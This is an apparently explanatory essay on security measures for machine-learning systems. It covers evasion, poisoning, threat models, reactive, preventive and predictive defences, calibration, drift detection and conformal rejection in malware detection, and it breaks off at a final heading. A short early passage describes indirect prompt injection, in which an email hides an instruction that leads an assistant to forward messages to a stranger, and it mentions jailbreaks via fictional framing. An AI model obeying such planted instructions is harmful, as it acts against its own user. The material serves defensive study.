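# Reactive, preventive and predictive security measures for machine-learning systems, and how each copes with model uncertainty

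## How learned systems are attacked, and what about them is uncertain

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such systems filter email, detect malicious software (malware), compare faces with identity documents, read road signs for cars and, as chatbots and agents, answer questions and act on a user's behalf. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave it readable. The field drew wider attention only around 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify the object in it.

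Defenders can respond to attacks that have happened, build in protection against attacks they assume could happen, or forecast particular attacks and failures. In each case they rely on beliefs about the model and the attacker that may be partly wrong or out of date.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter is the standard example. People label thousands of emails as spam or legitimate, and a training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels. In the simplest filters, each word has a weight, and an email counts as spam when the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, replace the single sum with many layers of arithmetic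 and have millions or billions of parameters.

The program code of such a filter is readable, but it only sets out the arithmetic. How the filter treats a particular email depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that explains very little to a human reader. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in a model's parameters as they often can in open-source software.

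Inputs unlike the training data add a further difficulty, because training pins down the model's behaviour only where there were examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set this out formally. Training looks for the model h with the lowest empirical risk, which is the average error over N labelled examples:

R_emp(h) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

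Here xᵢ is an email, yᵢ its label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The engineer cares about the true risk, which is the average error over the population of emails from which the sample came, but can only estimate it. Many models may do equally well on the sample but disagree about emails unlike any in it. Biggio and Roli call regions with few examples blind spots. Training can assign these regions to either class with hardly any increase in error on the examples, so the boundary's position there is more or less accidental. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that training relies on a partly random search, which can leave a network wrong even about some of its training examples.

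### Evasion, poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Spammers misspell words that are common in spam and add words that are common in ordinary mail, which lowers the message's spam score without changing what it offers. Researchers have used black and white stickers to make road-sign recognition systems misread signs. Real attackers tend to use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, as reported by Vassilev and colleagues, studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

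Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker could make a spam filter block legitimate mail by sending spam full of words from such mail and letting the filter learn from it. Biggio and Roli also count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun posting racist remarks.

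Language models brought two more attacks. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail when one of the emails contains an instruction to forward certain messages to a stranger's address. The user is the victim, despite typing nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases in which the user types the hostile instructions.

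A jailbreak is an attack in which the user writes a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the user might ask for the forbidden content as lines for a fictional character.

### The threat model

A defender preparing for any of these attacks needs a threat model, which is a written description of the attacker. Biggio and Roli's version covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

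Someone attacking a spam filter may want to get their own spam through while the filter otherwise works normally, to make the filter useless by having it block legitimate mail, or to extract private information from it. Attackers' knowledge ranges from complete access to the model and its training data (a white-box attack) to little more than the model's answers (a black-box attack). Even a black-box attacker knows that a spam filter sorts email and that wording probably matters. Attackers also differ in which inputs or training data they can alter, and in how much they can alter them. For example, spam must remain legible, and disguised malware must still run.

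Biggio and Roli combine the three in one expression. The attacker starts from some samples D, and Φ(D) is the set of altered versions within the attacker's means. The attacker then chooses

D* = the member D′ of Φ(D) for which A(D′, θ) is largest,

where A measures how far the altered samples achieve the goal and θ stands for what the attacker knows. The formula makes plain how conditional any security test is. A defence that holds for one A, one θ and one Φ has passed for that attacker only, and someone with more knowledge or a wider choice of changes may still get through. The case that matters most in practice is the adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

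Threat models can also assume too sophisticated an attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users. It concluded that tiny changes to an image's pixels, the attack most research assumes, are less of a concern for such systems than much cruder attacks, which are more probable and just as hard to stop. This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues saw in the phishing pages.

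### One filter, three messages

Suppose a company runs a spam filter whose training data consisted of English mail, and three messages arrive.

The first email reads, "The invoice you asked for is attached." Suppose that half of all emails with this wording are spam and half are real. The best possible answer is a 50 percent chance of spam, and a million more such emails would only confirm that figure. This is noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a coin toss. How much noise there is depends on what the model receives, though. If the engineer also gives the filter the sender's address, much of the ambiguity may disappear, but the model will need more data to fit.

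The second message is in Swahili, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use in an example. They ask whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who has never studied the language is as unsure as about a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. Model uncertainty is also a lack of knowledge, about how a learned component will behave on inputs unlike those in its training and test data. Most of the literature calls it epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats the two terms as equivalent, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman keep "model uncertainty" for one source of it, the choice of model family.

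The filter may give these two messages the same score. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that averaging over every hypothesis about a coin gives heads a probability of one half whether the coin is known to be fair or nothing is known about it. A score of 50 percent can likewise mean either that the two classes are known to be equally likely or that nothing is known about which is more likely.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that textbooks are too loose when they define epistemic uncertainty, as they often do, as the part that more data removes. In its construction, all training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the labels in a second region depend on a hidden bit that has no effect on the data in the first. More examples from the first region leave the uncertainty about a label in the second at exactly one bit, but a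 single labelled example from the second region reduces it to zero. The filter is in a similar position, because another million English emails will teach it next to nothing about Swahili ones, although it would need more than one Swahili email to learn the language. A very small proportion of the right data hardly helps either. If one email in a million is in Swahili, a training set of 100,000 emails has about a 90% chance of containing none.

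The third message is spam. Its sender tested versions on accounts behind the same filter, changing the wording until one got through. The filter may well give it a low spam score with high confidence. Collecting more of last year's mail would not show what to expect, because the sender chose the wording in response to the filter. Attacker uncertainty means not knowing who will attack, by what route and how often. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same difficulty without an attacker, using a coin. Repeated tosses give a good estimate of the coin's bias, but that estimate is worthless if someone may swap the coin between tosses.

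Some of the uncertainty about attacks can be handled by ordinary estimation, since a company's logs show how often past attacks came. Routes of attack that nobody has listed are harder to account for. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether the analyst's variables and categories are adequate, and an unlisted route of attack is a fair example. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a strange input can be an attack or a new but innocent phenomenon, and a defender may not be able to tell which.

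These distinctions are less firm than they look. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, and argues that a two-way split is too simple for all the purposes it is meant to serve. A defender mainly needs to know what would help classify a given message. Another feature would help with the invoice, labelled mail from a new source with the Swahili email, and information about the spammer with the last message.

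A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated filter gives each of a set of emails a 90 percent chance of being spam, about 90 percent of them are spam. This match is an average over the kind of email used to measure it, so it may not hold for mail in a new language or mail written to deceive. Rejection means withholding a prediction that seems unreliable and passing the case to a person or a fallback, as the phishing detector did when it sent uncertain pages to analysts. Rejection helps only when the model's output reflects the uncertainty, so the third message above would pass without review.

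### Drift, and why test accuracy says little about security

Drift is change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the right answers to them. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, distinguishes changes in the inputs, p(x), in the mix of classes, p(y), and in the relation between the two, p(y|x). For a spam filter, Christmas advertising changes p(x). When fraudsters start copying the wording of a bank's genuine notices, p(y|x) also changes, because the same text is now more often spam.

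Much drift is natural. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) lists seasons, shifts in demand and ageing sensors among its causes. Adversarial drift is change that attackers cause, and *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) gives it three characteristics: only the malicious samples change, the change depends on the model in use, and its purpose is to defeat that model. According to *Trident* (2026), another paper on malware detection, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services and revise the code until nothing flags it. Replacing the company's filter would not stop Christmas advertising from arriving, but it would give attackers a reason to change again. Distinguishing natural from adversarial drift as it happens is a separate measurement problem.

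Ordinary test accuracy does not measure how well a model withstands attack. Engineers hold back part of the labelled data, run the finished model on it and count the correct answers. The result is a fair forecast of the model's accuracy if future inputs come from the same population as the held-back data, but an attacker's inputs do not. A spam filter that classifies 99.9 percent of test emails correctly still gets 0.1 percent wrong, and a spammer who finds one wording it misses can send that wording a million times. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend measuring accuracy repeatedly as the simulated attack grows stronger. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate without an attack loses its accuracy sooner under attack.

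Testing a system against an attack is useful, but the result holds only for similar attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded with 0.025 percent of the malicious files, and they suggested that the detector was protected by being nonlinear. Biggio and Roli observe that the strategy suited linear classifiers, which are simpler. In the same year Biggio and colleagues published an attack that uses the classifier's own function to find the changes to a file that will lower the file's score fastest, and it evaded nonlinear classifiers as well. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

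## The three kinds of measure, defined and told apart

Reactive, preventive and predictive measures differ in the information that prompts and shapes them. A reactive measure responds to attacks the defender has observed and is shaped by them. A preventive measure is one the designer builds in beforehand against an assumed class of attacks, whether or not anyone has ever carried out such an attack. A predictive measure responds to a forecast of a particular future attack or failure. To be specific enough to act on, the forecast must give some idea of when the attack or failure will happen, who will cause it or which inputs it will involve. "Someone will eventually try to evade this filter" is too general, because it is true of every spam filter and gives no reason to act this month rather than next.

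### Three ways to defend a spam filter

At the company with the spam filter, employees who find spam in their inboxes press a button to report it, and every week the engineers add the reported messages to the training data and retrain the filter. This is a reactive measure. The filter learns wording that spammers have used, but only after some employees have received the spam, and it learns nothing from spam that nobody reports. The measure also depends on accurate reports. An employee who reports an unwanted newsletter as spam adds a wrong label to the training data, and an attacker with an account can add wrong labels on purpose.

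For a preventive measure, the engineers might assume that a spammer can replace up to k words of a message. They then train the filter to recognise every spam message in the training data even after the worst such change. In the notation of the threat model, the spammer's options for a message x are

Φₖ(x) = all messages that differ from x in at most k words.

These messages can be hypothetical, and there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are almost a million ways to replace one word of a 100-word email and about 500 billion ways to replace two. The engineers therefore need a way to find the worst case, or to put a bound on how bad it can be, without checking every message. They also have to choose k, which is a guess about the attacker. A spammer who replaces k + 1 words, or puts the text into a picture, is outside the assumed class, and the training may do nothing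 to stop that message.

Suppose it is March, fake tax-refund emails reached the company in each of the last three Aprils, and someone has just registered several web addresses resembling the tax office's. The engineers expect a campaign next month, so they lower the spam threshold for messages that mention refunds, send borderline ones to a person, and collect genuine tax-office emails to train the filter to tell real ones from fakes. In May they undo most of this. These measures are predictive because they act on a forecast. The forecast rests partly on past attacks, but the engineers have also inferred when the next attack will come and what kind of message it will use, and they may be wrong. If no campaign comes, the company has delayed real mail about refunds for no benefit. If the criminals impersonate a parcel service instead, the engineers have strengthened the wrong part of the filter.

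The same technique can serve as any of the three kinds of measure. Engineers can retrain a filter on spam that employees reported (reactive), on messages that a program altered (preventive), or on examples written to resemble next month's campaign (predictive). The defender can tell from the label what to check: the reports for the weekly retraining, the choice of Φₖ for the word-replacement defence, and the forecast for the April precautions.

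### The aviation scheme

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international standards for civil aviation, used a similar division in the second edition of its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2009). The manual sorted ways of collecting safety data into reactive, proactive and predictive, according to how serious an event had to be before collection started.

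Reactive collection starts after something has gone badly wrong, as in an accident investigation. Proactive collection starts after a less serious event, which probably did little or no damage. ICAO's examples were reporting systems, safety audits and surveys. Predictive collection doesn't need a triggering event. Airlines continually record data from ordinary flights, or send observers to watch crews at work, and analysts search the results for signs of emerging problems.

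ICAO's reason for watching ordinary flights was practical drift, its term for how daily practice gradually departs from designers' assumptions about technology, training and procedures once a system is in use. Equipment does not always work as expected, some procedures prove impractical, and staff find ways round the problems. ICAO held that no designer could anticipate every interaction between people, technology and circumstances, so someone had to observe actual practice. It also held that hazards are easiest to contain early. It therefore rated predictive methods as the most efficient and accident investigation alone as insufficient, though it wanted mature organisations to combine all three.

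ICAO's scheme uses "predictive" more loosely than the definitions above. It counts a recorder that logs every landing as predictive because the recorder collects data whether or not an incident occurs. By the same reasoning, logging the score of every email would qualify, even if nobody ever looked at the log. Under the stricter definition, the log becomes part of a predictive measure only when someone uses it to forecast a particular attack or failure and acts on the forecast.

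ICAO later dropped predictive methods as a separate category. The fourth edition of its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) names two main methods of identifying hazards, reactive and proactive, and lists flight data analysis, previously an example of a predictive method, as a source for the proactive one. It treats prediction only as a use of safety data, in which analysts spot adverse trends and emerging hazards. The binding standards now make the same distinction. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), applicable since 26 November 2026, requires airlines and other service providers to identify hazards through "a combination of reactive and proactive methods". ICAO's online guidance likewise describes a technique for scoring past incidents as reactive and one for analysing whole systems for hazards as proactive.

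One plausible explanation is that proactive and predictive measures were too similar for the distinction to be useful. Both meant looking for trouble before an accident, often in the same data. A definition that requires a forecast is easier to apply, because the defender can track how often the forecasts are right.

### Reactive and proactive in machine-learning security

Research on attacks against machine learning mostly divides security measures into two classes. Biggio and Roli describe reactive security as a repeating exchange in which the attacker studies the defence and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and devises a countermeasure. In their example, spammers began in 2005 to put their text into attached images, which text-only filters could not read. Defenders responded with digital fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images.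 The spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters websites use to block spam bots, so defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

In the same account, proactive security means going through this exchange before releasing the system. The designer models the attacker, simulates the attacks that seem relevant, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats these steps. Biggio and Roli list three reactive defences: detecting new attacks quickly, retraining often, and having experts check the classifier's decisions. They divide proactive defences into security by design, which should hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, and security by obscurity, which hides information from an attacker who is probing it.

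Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, draw the same line and attach a quantity to each side. Proactive measures aim to raise δ_P, the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the model. Reactive measures aim to reduce δ_R, the time the defender needs to notice the damage and repair it. Suppose, as a simplification, that attacker and defender keep taking turns and that each repaired filter takes equally long to beat. The filter then works for this share of the time:

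δ_P / (δ_P + δ_R)

If spammers need three days to get past the filter and the company needs two to notice and retrain, the filter works 60 percent of the time. Either doubling the spammers' time or halving the company's would raise the figure to 75 percent.

In practice the two quantities affect each other, which is the main concern of Sethi and colleagues. A measure that raises δ_P can also raise δ_R. For example, a filter that accepts only messages very similar to known legitimate mail is hard to evade. But a spammer who does evade it has had to learn what legitimate mail looks like, so the defender struggles to detect the resulting spam or retrain against it. A simpler filter that uses fewer features is easier to evade, but it reveals less to the spammer, and the spam that evades it is easier to tell from real mail.

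"Proactive" covers both prevention and prediction in this literature. Sethi and colleagues compare the problem to guarding a precious artefact. Surveillance and alarms are reactive, while thicker walls, chains, locks and keeping track of suspects with a history of theft are all proactive. Tracking suspects depends on a forecast, because it helps only if one of them turns out to be the thief, whereas a thick wall obstructs any thief. Biggio and Roli's proactive defences similarly include detecting attackers' probes. A defender who sees one account send fifty variants of the same message has reason to expect a campaign with similar wording and can prepare for it.

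The word "predictive" does not always mean forecasting either. Sethi and colleagues file under proactive security a method that Colbaugh and Glass published in 2012 as "predictive defense". It chooses the filter's weights w by solving

min over w, max over a, of [ −α‖a‖³ + β‖w‖³ + Σ loss(yᵢ, wᵀ(xᵢ + a)) ]

Here xᵢ is a message described by numbers, yᵢ is its correct label, and a is a change that an imagined attacker adds to the messages. The attacker picks the a that causes the most errors, minus a penalty, set by α, for large changes. The defender picks the weights that minimize the result, with a second penalty, set by β, to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the filter does worse on new ones. The formula predicts how a rational attacker would respond to a given filter, but it relies on an assumed class of changes and an assumed penalty for making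 them, and doesn't specify a date, campaign or particular attacker. It is therefore a preventive measure by the definitions used here, and it can fail if real spammers have other options or face different constraints.

The two-way division goes back at least to *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009), which compared reactive with proactive defence mathematically. Some three-way divisions have a third class other than predictive. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) sorts defences into preventive, reactive and certifiable, according to when and how they intervene. Its reactive defences include detectors that run while the system is in use, even if nobody has yet observed an attack, so "reactive" there describes when a defence acts. Certifiable defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change of a stated kind and size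 can alter the model's output on a given input. Since someone has to state the kind and size of change in advance, they are preventive measures with unusually strong evidence behind them.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

European law lists the tasks that security measures must perform instead of dividing the measures into classes. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for screening job applicants, to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 15*, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks". These attacks include evasion and the poisoning of training data or ready-made model components.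 The full list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also includes attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

"Prevent" describes preventive measures, and "respond to" and "resolve" describe reactive ones. Detection can serve either. None of the verbs refers to forecasting, although a company could presumably count a predictive measure as preventing attacks.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

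### Hard cases

Some common measures are hard to place. It usually helps to ask what would have to be false for the measure to fail.

Biggio and Roli list frequent retraining among reactive defences. This seems right even for a spam filter that retrains every Sunday, whether or not there was an attack that week, because the reported spam determines what the filter learns. The schedule determines only how long the defender waits. An attack that starts at a random moment has three and a half days on average before the next retraining, and longer if reports come in late. The measure fails if the reports are wrong or missing, or if the spammers change their wording more than once a week. If the engineers retrain early because they expect a campaign in April, however, the new date rests on a forecast. And if the new data contain only ordinary mail, the retraining responds to natural drift rather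 than to attackers.

Adversarial training means training a model on simulated attacks with the correct labels attached. It is usually a preventive measure, but it becomes partly reactive when engineers base the simulated attacks on observed ones, for example by generating thousands of variants of each spam message from last month. The variants still depend on an assumption about how spammers will modify their messages. Last month's reports may have missed the most successful spam because nobody noticed it. Even if the reports are accurate, the next attack may not be a variant of anything in them. For example, training on reworded text messages would not have prepared a filter for image spam. Observations can still help correct the assumptions. Biggio and Roli suggest checking whether real attackers behave as the designer supposed, and using observed attacks to improve the simulated ones.

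An anomaly alarm goes off when an input looks unlike the data the model has seen. Biggio and Roli include attack detection in both of their lists, and the alarm can be preventive or reactive depending on how it is used. If a spam filter automatically withholds every unusual message, the measure is preventive, because the designer has built in a defence against an assumed class of attacks, those that look unusual. If the alarm brings in an analyst, who finds a new kind of spam and adds it to the training data, the response is reactive. Under ICAO's 2009 scheme, the alarm would have counted as predictive because it monitors routine traffic, even though it doesn't forecast anything.

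Whichever way the company uses it, the alarm depends on an estimate of what normal mail looks like, and errors in that estimate can make it flag harmless messages or miss attacks. A harmless message from a new customer in Swahili would set it off because it is unusual. Even a good alarm can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million messages arrive in a day, 100 of them are attacks, and the alarm catches 90 percent of the attacks but also goes off for 1 percent of harmless messages. The analysts then face about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. A stricter alarm catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, as Biggio and Roli point out for classifiers that reject unfamiliar inputs. It may still miss spam whose author has copied the style of ordinary business mail.

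The last case is a flaw that testers found and engineers fixed before anyone exploited it. The testers may be people or, increasingly, programs that search for attacks automatically. The fix is preventive, even though it responds to a specific problem, because the testers observed a weakness in the model and not an attack. Biggio and Roli's proactive cycle of simulated attacks and countermeasures describes the same activity.

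Reported spam shows what some attackers actually do, while a successful test shows that an attack is possible but not that anyone would bother with it. The engineers may therefore spend a month on a weakness that no spammer would ever have found. Their repair may also be too narrow. If the testers got spam through by replacing "refund" with "repayment", adding that one message to the training data may still let through spam that uses any of dozens of other synonyms.

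## Measuring uncertainty and drift while under attack

Reactive, preventive and predictive measures all need some sign that the model is unreliable. Engineers have to notice that spam is getting through before they can retrain a spam filter in response to an attack. A filter that passes doubtful messages to a person needs a score that identifies them, and a forecast that the filter will soon fail usually relies on evidence that its inputs or errors have begun to change. The sign may be the model's own confidence, disagreement among several models, or a statistical test that compares recent inputs with older ones. It may also come from an assessor, a second model that estimates the first model's chance of success on a given input.

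Researchers have mostly tested measures of uncertainty and drift on data that changed unintentionally. Relying on them is harder during an attack, because an attacker who can manipulate a model's answer may also be able to manipulate the warning signal.

### Confidence on changed data

A neural network classifier computes a number for each class and rescales these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The largest share is the usual confidence score. This calculation doesn't check whether the input resembles the training data, so a filter trained on English mail may classify a message in Swahili with high confidence.

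Researchers often measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the n predictions fall into bin b. A model that always gives 90 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.10.

The most common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. After training, engineers divide the model's class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, and choose the T that best fits some held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. Ensembles take more computation, because engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and average their outputs. These outputs tend to match where the training examples determine the answer and differ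 in the gaps between examples, so the averaged confidence is lower in those gaps.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran a large study comparing methods for measuring uncertainty on data that had drifted from the training data. According to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), recalibration after training was not enough, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

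Both findings have mostly held up, with complications. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 variants of it, most of them artificially corrupted. The older models were overconfident and became more so as the corruption grew. The recent ones were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled this bias, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Temperature scaling worked very well on ordinary photographs, where it cut one recent model's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. On the most corrupted photographs, it left another recent model's ECE 0.034 higher than with no correction.

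Temperature scaling can fail when the data change because engineers choose T on clean data, which contain no information about the coming change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE on heavily clouded images, from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly, while a different output layer, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the overconfidence.

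Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks to study calibration under real changes in the data, such as a new scanner or a different patient population. Ensembles were among the most effective methods, and ensembles of models pretrained on very large general datasets did best. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data helped. But methods that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on ordinary data, so a defender has to decide which matters more.

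Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give better confidence estimates on mathematics problems, and the improvement carried over to two sets of unfamiliar questions, though calibration there remained imperfect. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models in some languages and tested them in others. Its method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities, but the method's mathematical guarantee no longer held once the language changed.

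### Drift detectors

A confidence score describes a single input, whereas a drift detector looks for change across many. In the usual design, described by Hinder and colleagues, the detector uses a statistical test to compare a reference window of older inputs with a window of recent ones. It raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Whether drift is detected depends partly on the test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the windows one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half of a company's mail used to mention invoices and the other half refunds, but now half mentions both and half mentions neither. Each word is still as frequent as before, so the test detects no change. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole inputs, so it would detect the change.

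The choice of windows can also cause a detector to miss drift. Hinder and colleagues prove that a two-window detector misses a change, even with unlimited data, exactly when the change averages out to the same value in both windows of every pair it compares. A detector that always compares the last seven days with the seven before them will therefore never detect a pattern that repeats every week. In the paper's simulations, a detector with a fixed reference window of 100 samples missed a periodic change that the same test found in nearly every run with a window of 150. Running several detectors with different windows helps because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

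A detector's failure to register some changes can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues monitored pressure in a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. Their detector responded to weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly to a leak when it used one-week windows.

Tests on inputs alone cannot reliably detect fraud that copies a bank's genuine wording. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that this kind of change, which can leave the input distribution unchanged, is harder to observe and more damaging than a change in the inputs.

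Attackers can make drift harder to detect by altering only a few inputs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated a well-known comparison of drift tests in which 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images had changed, and found that adversarial changes were the hardest to detect, of the kinds tested, when the altered share was small. Attackers can also plant data to mislead the detector. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that the usual detectors rely on simple statistics with no protection against poisoning. Planted data can delay a model's adjustment to a real change, make it overreact, or use up the few labels a defender can afford.

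### Conformal evaluation, step by step

Conformal evaluation assesses each prediction individually by measuring how unusual the input is compared with past examples of its predicted class. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents Transcendent, a version for malware detection that improves on an earlier system, Transcend.

The engineers first set aside some labelled apps, called calibration cases, that the classifier does not train on. They then choose a measure of strangeness, written α, and use it to score each calibration case. In the main experiments, the classifier separates malicious from harmless apps with a flat boundary, and an app counts as stranger the closer it lies to that boundary.

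When a new app arrives, the classifier labels it, say as harmless. The system computes the app's strangeness and compares it with the scores of the n calibration cases in the harmless class. In the standard form, the p-value is

p = (number of calibration cases with α at least as large as the new app's + 1) / (n + 1)

where the added ones count the new app itself. With 999 calibration cases, 9 of them at least as strange as the new app, p = (9 + 1) / 1000 = 0.01. If the threshold is 0.05, the system rejects the prediction and sends the app to an analyst. Barbero and colleagues leave out the added ones, which gives 9/999, or about 0.009, and the same decision.

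Transcendent chooses a separate threshold for each class by trying many random combinations on the calibration data. It keeps the combination that gives the best results on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15 percent of apps.

A p-value of 0.01 means that an ordinary member of the class would look at least this strange about once in a hundred times. It is not the probability that the label is right. This interpretation requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If there are a thousand cases including the new app, the app is then equally likely to hold any rank from strangest to most typical, so its chance of being among the ten strangest is 10 in 1000. Similarly, a threshold of 0.05 will reject about 5 percent of ordinary apps.

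An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the new case based on the old cases or the model, so its rank is no longer random. Barbero and colleagues treat a low p-value as a sign that the assumption no longer holds and that the app has drifted. But a high p-value does not show that the assumption holds. If an attacker can move malware deep into the region of harmless apps, its p-value might be 0.6, and the system will accept it as a typical harmless app.

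### How well rejection has worked on malware

Barbero and colleagues evaluated Transcendent on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps, then tested on the remaining 48 months in order. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of malware found with the share of malware alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

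F1 averaged 0.48 over the four years without rejection and 0.95 among the predictions that Transcendent accepted. This version of Transcendent splits the training data into ten parts, calibrates on each in turn and takes a majority vote. A version with a single split, which needs less computation, raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.76. When the researchers instead set thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities, the ten-part version reached only 0.53 and the single-split version did no better than with no rejection.

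Transcendent sent about 26 apps a day to analysts, within the 80 a day that an earlier study estimated an average company could label. With the single split, F1 among rejected predictions was zero, so every malicious app that Transcendent rejected would otherwise have been labelled harmless. This score does not show that rejecting the harmless apps was justified, because F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier labels correctly.

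A later test, which shares an author with Transcendent, was much less favourable. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compared sixteen confidence scores, four of them from Transcendent, over 30 months, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They updated the classifiers every month with 400 new labels and replaced Transcendent's threshold search with a rule that needs no labels, because a company would seldom have enough of them.

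Each month, the 400 apps with the least confident predictions made up about 12 percent of arrivals and 17 to 31 percent of errors, depending on the score used to measure confidence. This is better than picking apps at random, but even the best score missed more than two thirds of the errors. When confidence was measured with the score from a detector called CADE, the most confident 1 percent of predictions were wrong 16.8 percent of the time, about twice the typical overall error rate.

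Rejection lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen scores, because it removed correct detections of malware faster than it removed mistakes. All four Transcendent versions improved F1 by 6 to 7 percentage points, but the best reached only 45 percent. They also became worse at ranking errors. For the best version, the probability that a wrong prediction looked less certain than a right one (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.71 in the first six months to 0.61 in the last six. For the same classifier without Transcendent, it fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

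The two studies differ in their apps, thresholds and updating, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.45 does not measure how much Transcendent has degraded over time. Herzog and colleagues also ran some of the methods on three older datasets, where F1 mostly held steady or rose. But on one of them, a classifier's F1 improved month after month while its confidence became worse than chance at identifying its errors. A company that monitored only F1 would have no reason to distrust the confidence score it uses to choose what its analysts review.

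### Why most alarms are false

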